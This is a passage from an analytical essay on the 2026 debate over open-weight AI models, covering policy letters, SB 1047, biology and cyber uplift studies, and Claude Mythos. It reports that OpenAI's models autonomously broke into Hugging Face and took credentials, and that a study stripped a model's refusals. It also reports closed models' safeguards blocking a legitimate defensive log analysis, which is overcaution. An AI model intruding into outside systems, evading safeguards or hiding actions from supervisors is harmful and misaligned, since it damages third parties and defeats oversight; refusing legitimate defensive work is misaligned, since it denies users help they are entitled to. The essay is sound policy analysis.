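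The letter's list of signatories grew quickly. PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter*, published no earlier than 27 July, dated all 77 signatures to 24 July, but they include those of OpenAI and Google, which signed over the following weekend. Willison counted 235 names on 2 August. Microsoft's copy, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has about 270 but keeps the original date of 24 July. Anthropic is not on any of these versions.

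Like Anthropic, OpenAI and Google depend on closed models, as Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) pointed out, but they signed, and signing did not oblige them to release anything. If a company gives up almost nothing by signing, its signature is weak evidence of its motives. A refusal is not much stronger evidence, although many people took Anthropic's as an admission of self-interest.

Amodei answered on 27 July in a statement published by Anthropic. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities were "a public good". He said that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would protect companies like his from competition but would do nothing about criminals or hostile governments. He asked instead for tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation (training one model on another's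 outputs), and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

Mike Masnick (2026), who edits the technology blog Techdirt, thought Amodei's proposals would effectively ban open models. In his paraphrase, Amodei opposed banning the models but wanted to ban "all the conditions that make quality open weight models possible". This is fairer to some of the proposals than to others.

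Masnick concedes that the chip controls predate this dispute and are not aimed at a business model. Amodei argues that China cannot make enough advanced chips, so withholding American ones slows the development of its models, whether or not they can be downloaded. Users would still have fewer good open-weight models to choose from, because the best ones came from China. American developers of open models would keep their supply of chips.

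Masnick objects most to the proposed crackdown on distillation. He argues that if testing detects dangerous capabilities however a model acquired them, the crackdown adds nothing to safety and only hurts cheaper competitors. He is right about misuse. But Amodei proposed the crackdown mainly to stop an authoritarian government from catching up with the United States, and no pre-release test would detect a model that China trained in secret for its army. Still, the crackdown would protect Anthropic's investment, and Amodei acknowledged that many of the companies it would hit release their weights.

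Amodei and Masnick may both overrate distillation. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, reports that Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, did not think distillation could explain how well Kimi K3 performed. Ball's opinion deserves extra weight because his employer had been warning against distillation. If he is right, a crackdown would slow China less than Amodei hopes, and it would also do less damage to open models than Masnick fears.

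Masnick admits that mandatory testing would bind Anthropic too, though he expects it to turn into paperwork that only the largest companies can afford. Amodei spoke well of proposals that exempt startups' and universities' less capable models. There is some evidence that Anthropic accepts burdens on itself. In Massachusetts it endorsed a bill with independent tests every six months and civil penalties, while OpenAI endorsed a version without them.

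Even with small developers exempt, a rule could allow the release of a closed model and block an open one with the same capability, a problem Masnick does not raise. Suppose a test finds that a model can help with serious cyberattacks. The developer of a closed model can add filters, watch for misuse and release it anyway, as Anthropic did with Fable. The developer of an open-weight model cannot rely on filters, because users can remove them. Blocking the open model is sensible if the capability is dangerous, but otherwise it puts open models at a disadvantage for no good reason. Amodei answers that the decision should depend on the tests, and that research may make open weights safer.

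Open models remained available in the short run. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported on 5 August that the White House's new framework for reviewing models before release expressly did not restrict open models after release. Officials were still arguing separately about the use of Chinese models.

### What the accusers gain

Self-interest is as much a reason to doubt reassurances about AI risk as it is to doubt warnings. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, argued that everyone speaking against a ban on Chinese models had a business reason to do so. Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs the models, and it needs new customers because OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to depend on it less. It would also lose sales in China under the chip controls that Amodei wants. Replit builds its service on other companies' models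 and wants them to be cheap, and its president told Forlini that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure". Forlini suspected that OpenAI did not want the government deciding which models a company may offer.

Investors have as much at stake. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) told a California senator in 2024 that its funds held investments in nearly 100 AI developers, some of them open-source. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, is committed to open source and has raised about €1 billion.

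LeCun has also argued against his own commercial interest. According to TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026), he condemned the June order against Anthropic, a closed rival whose head he had attacked in 2023. If he only wanted to help open models, he could have welcomed the order. His objection is good evidence that he sincerely opposes restrictions on AI, although it does not show that the restrictions are unnecessary.

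### False fears about SB 1047

In 2024, supporters of SB 1047, a California bill by Senator Scott Wiener, in turn accused venture capitalists of frightening startup founders with things that were not in the bill. It was meant to prevent catastrophes such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing more than $500 million in damage. It would have required developers of models that cost over $100 million to train to take reasonable care, write a safety plan and submit to yearly audits.

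The most alarming claim came in a letter organised by Y Combinator, a firm that funds and trains startups, in which founders wrote that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse". a16z's *SB 1047 what you need to know with Anjney Midha* gave a milder version, that misrepresenting a model's capabilities to the new regulator could mean jail for perjury. Wiener protested to both firms in a public letter, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024).

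Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) explains that Y Combinator's version was wrong because perjury in California requires knowingly stating something false. A developer who honestly failed to foresee misuse would not have committed it. The milder version was closer to the law. In its reply, a16z (2024) rejected the label "fearmongers" and accepted that perjury generally requires purposeful conduct, but argued that having to swear to vague estimates of risk would scare developers anyway.

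Like IBM's sales pitch, this campaign made the risk personal, and few founders were likely to check the text of the bill. But the claim about prison was specific enough for a lawyer to refute, unlike IBM's hints about the future.

The argument about small companies was weaker than a16z made it sound. Its letter to Wiener said that the bill covered fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model, "regardless of training costs". But the letter also quotes a computing-power threshold for fine-tuning, and names only three existing models whose training had probably used that much. The firm had a better point about other modifications to large models, for which it could find no threshold.

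Opponents had a stronger case about open models. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher at Stanford, said that the bill's "kill switch" would destroy open-source AI, because developers cannot shut down copies they no longer control. Brookings found the wording at the time ambiguous, and the legislature later limited the requirement to models under the developer's control. Even after that change, a jury might have decided that releasing a dangerous model's weights was not reasonable care.

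In response to the fears, legislators replaced the penalty of perjury with civil liability and dropped a requirement of "reasonable assurance", which critics had wrongly described as a demand for proof of safety. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024.

OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, although supporting it would have been an opportunity to burden their rivals with safety rules. Anthropic obtained an amendment that let the state sue only once serious harm had happened or was imminent. Lovely (2024), in *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*, concluded that AI's leading industrialists want regulation only until someone tries to regulate them. That fits Bryson's accusation that talk of superintelligence helps companies avoid regulation better than it fits LeCun's accusation of regulatory capture. But the episode does not rule out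 regulatory capture elsewhere, because a company that opposed this bill could still lobby for another that mainly burdened its competitors.

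## Whether the dangers warned of are real

Someone who calls a warning about AI false may mean that AI is not dangerous, that publishing a model's weights adds nothing to the existing danger, or that the warning is too vague to check. One of these can be true without the others. AI could be very dangerous even if a particular open model makes no difference because people can get the same help from a search engine or another company's model. A vague warning can also turn out to be right.

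### What publishing the weights changes

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) says that open-weight models "come with no undo button". Removing their safeguards used to take time and expertise, but according to WBUR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), it has recently become much easier and more popular. Because an open-weight model runs on the user's own machines, its developer can't see what anyone asks it.

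That privacy also benefits users with confidential data, such as hospitals. Researchers can study the weights directly and repeat an experiment on exactly the same model years later, whereas developers of closed models regularly retire theirs.

However, inspection protects people less with AI models than with Linux. A programmer who finds a flaw in Linux can write a fix, and users will want to install it. Someone who finds that a model gives dangerous help can publicize it, but people who want that help will keep the copy they have.

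### Marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed judging open models by their *marginal risk*, the danger they add beyond that of closed models and older tools such as web search. Their framework has six steps. The analyst identifies the threat and who might carry it out, how much of the harm already happens, and what defences exist. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models make the harm worse, assesses how easily new defences could cope, and states the assumptions behind the answer.

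One example Kapoor and colleagues give is sexual images of real people, altered without their consent. People had long made these with Photoshop, and a single bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000. Social media platforms could take the images down. Open image models still made the problem worse, because users could adapt them to depict a particular person and then share the adapted model with people who had no technical skill. A closed image generator can block such requests, but users of an open one can easily get round its guardrails. Defence is difficult because many of these models run on a laptop or phone, although authorities can still act against versions built for the purpose. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was considerable, and there were already real victims. Open release therefore adds danger in at least this case, though the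 danger is not catastrophic.

They reached the opposite conclusion about automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the new models too. But they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and that improvements in the models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

Kapoor and colleagues also applied the framework to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete, though they added that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong. Some of the group worked for organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face, but anyone can apply the six steps to the same studies and check the result.

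### From GPT-2 to the first trials

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that produced unusually fluent text. The company published a small version but withheld the full 1.5-billion-parameter model because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It then released larger versions in stages. That August two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a reproduction of the full model, which had taken about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI released its own full model in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

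OpenAI's delayed release of GPT-2 is a fair example of a laboratory overestimating a model, and of how soon outsiders can copy one. But OpenAI described the delay as an experiment in responsible release and did not predict a disaster. GPT-2's harmlessness is also poor evidence about the dangers of later models that can do far more.

By 2023 the main worry was biological weapons. A policy paper led by Elizabeth Seger of the Centre for the Governance of AI had argued that the most capable models might be too dangerous to release openly. The pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn checked its citations on biological risk and found that most of the evidence traced back to one classroom exercise, in which students had asked chatbots about pandemic pathogens. The exercise had no comparison group, so it could not show whether students with only a search engine would have learned as much. The best of the remaining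 evidence was Anthropic's account of tests whose data outsiders could not see. 1a3orn also complained that one funder, Open Philanthropy, had paid for most of the weak papers. People were citing the danger as an established finding when nobody had measured it, though these gaps in the evidence did not show that chatbots were harmless.

In January 2024 RAND, an American research organisation, published a study in which Christopher Mouton, Caleb Lucas and Ella Guest asked small teams to plan a biological attack, on paper only. Some teams had the internet and a chatbot, and a comparison group had only the internet. Each team had seven weeks, and experts then scored how workable the plans were. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists the study as having 15 teams and a p-value of 0.64, meaning that if the chatbots made no difference,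 chance alone would about 64% of the time produce a gap between the groups at least as large as the one observed.

With so few teams, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The chatbots also sometimes refused to help, which an open model with its safeguards removed would not do. But OpenAI found much the same that month in a study of 50 experts and 50 students, some of whom were given GPT-4. The model gave them at most a mild advantage, which was not statistically significant. In early 2024, then, the evidence about existing models favored people who called the biological warnings exaggerated.

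### What the newer biology studies found

The models improved quickly. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, reports that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 was outperforming 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

In August 2025 OpenAI, one of the companies that critics accuse of trying to suppress open models, released two open models called gpt-oss. Developers of open models had usually reported how often a model refused unsafe requests, which means little if anyone can remove the refusals. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) played the part of a skilled attacker with at least a million dollars' worth of computing. They trained the larger gpt-oss model until it refused almost nothing, then trained it further on biology, giving it a web browser, and separately on hacking exercises.

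Even after this training, the model did worse overall than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its "High" threshold for dangerous capabilities. It did somewhat better on biology than other open models, and Wallace and colleagues concluded that its release might add a small amount of biological capability. That estimate may be too high, because they did not give those models the same training. OpenAI was also judging its own release, and o3 was no longer the most worrying model available for comparison, since OpenAI had just begun treating a newer closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as High for biology.

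*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) measured how much AI models help people with little biological experience, which a model's own test scores do not show. The study gave 57 such people difficult problems to solve at a computer, some of which took up to 13 hours. Those with AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four tests that experts took, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use AI. Nearly 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

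In hands-on work, however, AI did not clearly help novices. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 novices eight weeks in a real laboratory to attempt tasks that together represented the process of making a virus. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did get further at almost every intermediate stage. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

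When LLMs didn't uplift novices in the lab, many people took this as a sign that biology depends on manual skill that a chatbot cannot teach. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found another cause in the participants' notebooks and chat records. In one task, 56 people in the AI group had apparently chosen the right materials, but only 12 of them (21%) succeeded at the bench. The notebooks showed that only 29 had actually used the right materials and method, which puts the success rate among those people at 41%. Some of the failures that looked like clumsiness were therefore mistakes in choosing materials or method, a step that a computer could have done, and the models had often given wrong advice. Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes.

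The laboratory trial is therefore good evidence about mid-2025 models but weaker evidence about today's. Rodriguez and colleagues think a new trial might find more benefit, but that is still a prediction. The trial also did not include trained biologists, who need less help than novices and are closer to being able to do serious harm.

Developers have begun to consider marginal risk when deciding whether to release a model. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November with the company's first open-weight model, describes a small trial that compared Beam with Kimi K3, the Chinese model announced in July. The trial found that Beam gave no material extra help, though one this small is likely to miss a modest difference.

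The choice of Kimi K3 as the baseline also shows a weakness in the method. If each developer compares its model with the last open one, every release can look like a small step, and nobody has to account for the total change. A comparison with the tools of 2023 would give a very different result. A single developer can fairly reply that withholding its model would not remove those already released.

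### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. According to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser without human guidance. Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to the model, to secure their software under a programme called Project Glasswing. Some critics dismissed the warning as marketing, but it was specific enough for outsiders to check.

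*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reviewed the public evidence two months later. It distinguished finding a flaw from writing an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. On a combined index of about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit writing, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. Some people who saw no advance over OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had been looking at results for an early version of Mythos.

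The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 organisations, recorded serious flaws were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free usage, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had spent that much on running them. In curl, which is widely used and heavily checked software, Mythos found one minor flaw. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos's abilities were not just hype, but could not confirm a large advance in both skills.

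The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested the model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. In one simulated network, Mythos completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, which no other model had done. AISI doesn't sell the model, so it doesn't share Anthropic's commercial interest in impressive results.

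*Model Panic*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, accepts that Mythos was as powerful as Anthropic said but argues that restricting it controlled access to one model and not to the capability. Within weeks, the security firms Vidoc and Aisle reported comparable results from running older open-weight models against the same software. The Japanese company Sakana AI said its system for coordinating several models matched Mythos.

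This is persuasive about finding flaws, where Mythos's lead was already in doubt, but less so about exploits. Epoch AI describes Aisle's result more modestly, saying that small open models recognised several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. Recognising a flaw is easier than building a working attack on it.

A delay can be useful even if the capability spreads. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time, when defenders with the best closed systems can repair software before everyone has similar abilities. In July 2026 it estimated that open models were four to seven months behind on cyber skills, down from a previous six to ten. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives the newest figure, six to seven months as of 16 October. For abilities in general, Epoch AI found in May that the lag had averaged four months since January. R Street is right that restrictions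 do not contain a capability for long, but half a year is long enough to fix many flaws.

The lag also means that open models now have abilities that worried people when closed models showed them earlier in the year. In late October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each. Researchers ran the model, so this is evidence of ability, not of misuse. But it undermines the assumption that better models would not change the balance much, which underlay the reassuring verdict of 2024.

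### The Hugging Face intrusion

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts most of the world's open-weight models, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the agent reached some internal datasets and several credentials over a weekend, but that the company found no sign of tampering with its public models. Hugging Face did not know who was responsible, or whether the agent used an open or a closed model.

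Five days later OpenAI announced that its own models were behind the breach. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. An AI system did real damage to an outside company, and keeping the weights secret did not prevent it, because the attack came from the laboratory that held them. This counts against assuming that closed models are safe, but it does not make open release safer, since a criminal could use an equally capable open model to do the same thing on purpose.

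The response to the attack provides some of the best evidence for open weights. Hugging Face first asked commercial closed models to analyse the record of more than 17,000 events, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the record was full of real attack code. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an earlier open-weight model from Z.ai, on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and the stolen credentials did not leave the company's systems a second time. Hugging Face said this was not an argument against safeguards on closed models. The developer of a closed model could exempt defenders it has vetted, as Anthropic did with Glasswing, but a company in the middle of an attack may not have time to apply.

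People disagree about how far one such success generalises. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Delangue argues that a system that stops one attack can help to stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can. Open models help defenders most when they have the staff and hardware to run them, as Hugging Face did.

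### What the misuse studies cannot test

These studies do not settle whether AI poses an existential risk. Kapoor and colleagues explicitly excluded AI takeover from their framework. A biology trial can give AI to one group, withhold it from another and count who succeeds, but nobody can run such a trial to test whether humanity would survive superhuman AI. Whether chatbots help novices a little or a lot in a biology trial, the result neither proves nor refutes the view that advanced AI will escape human control. Misuse bears on existential risk only where it could itself cause a catastrophe on that scale, as with an engineered pandemic.

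The lack of a catastrophe so far proves little either way. Özcan and colleagues warn against mistaking it for evidence of safety. Their warning goes slightly too far for models that have been available for years, because if those models made mass harm easy, someone would probably have caused some by now. The warning is correct for models much more capable than any yet built. But it also lets believers in the danger treat every year without a catastrophe as irrelevant, and Andreessen complained that nothing could falsify their predictions.

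People who fear extinction can partly answer that complaint by predicting what should happen first. They could predict, for example, that as AI agents become more capable, they will more often bypass restrictions or hide their actions from their supervisors. Researchers can test such claims on existing models, and a run of failed predictions would be a reason to worry less. The Statement on AI Risk contains no such prediction.
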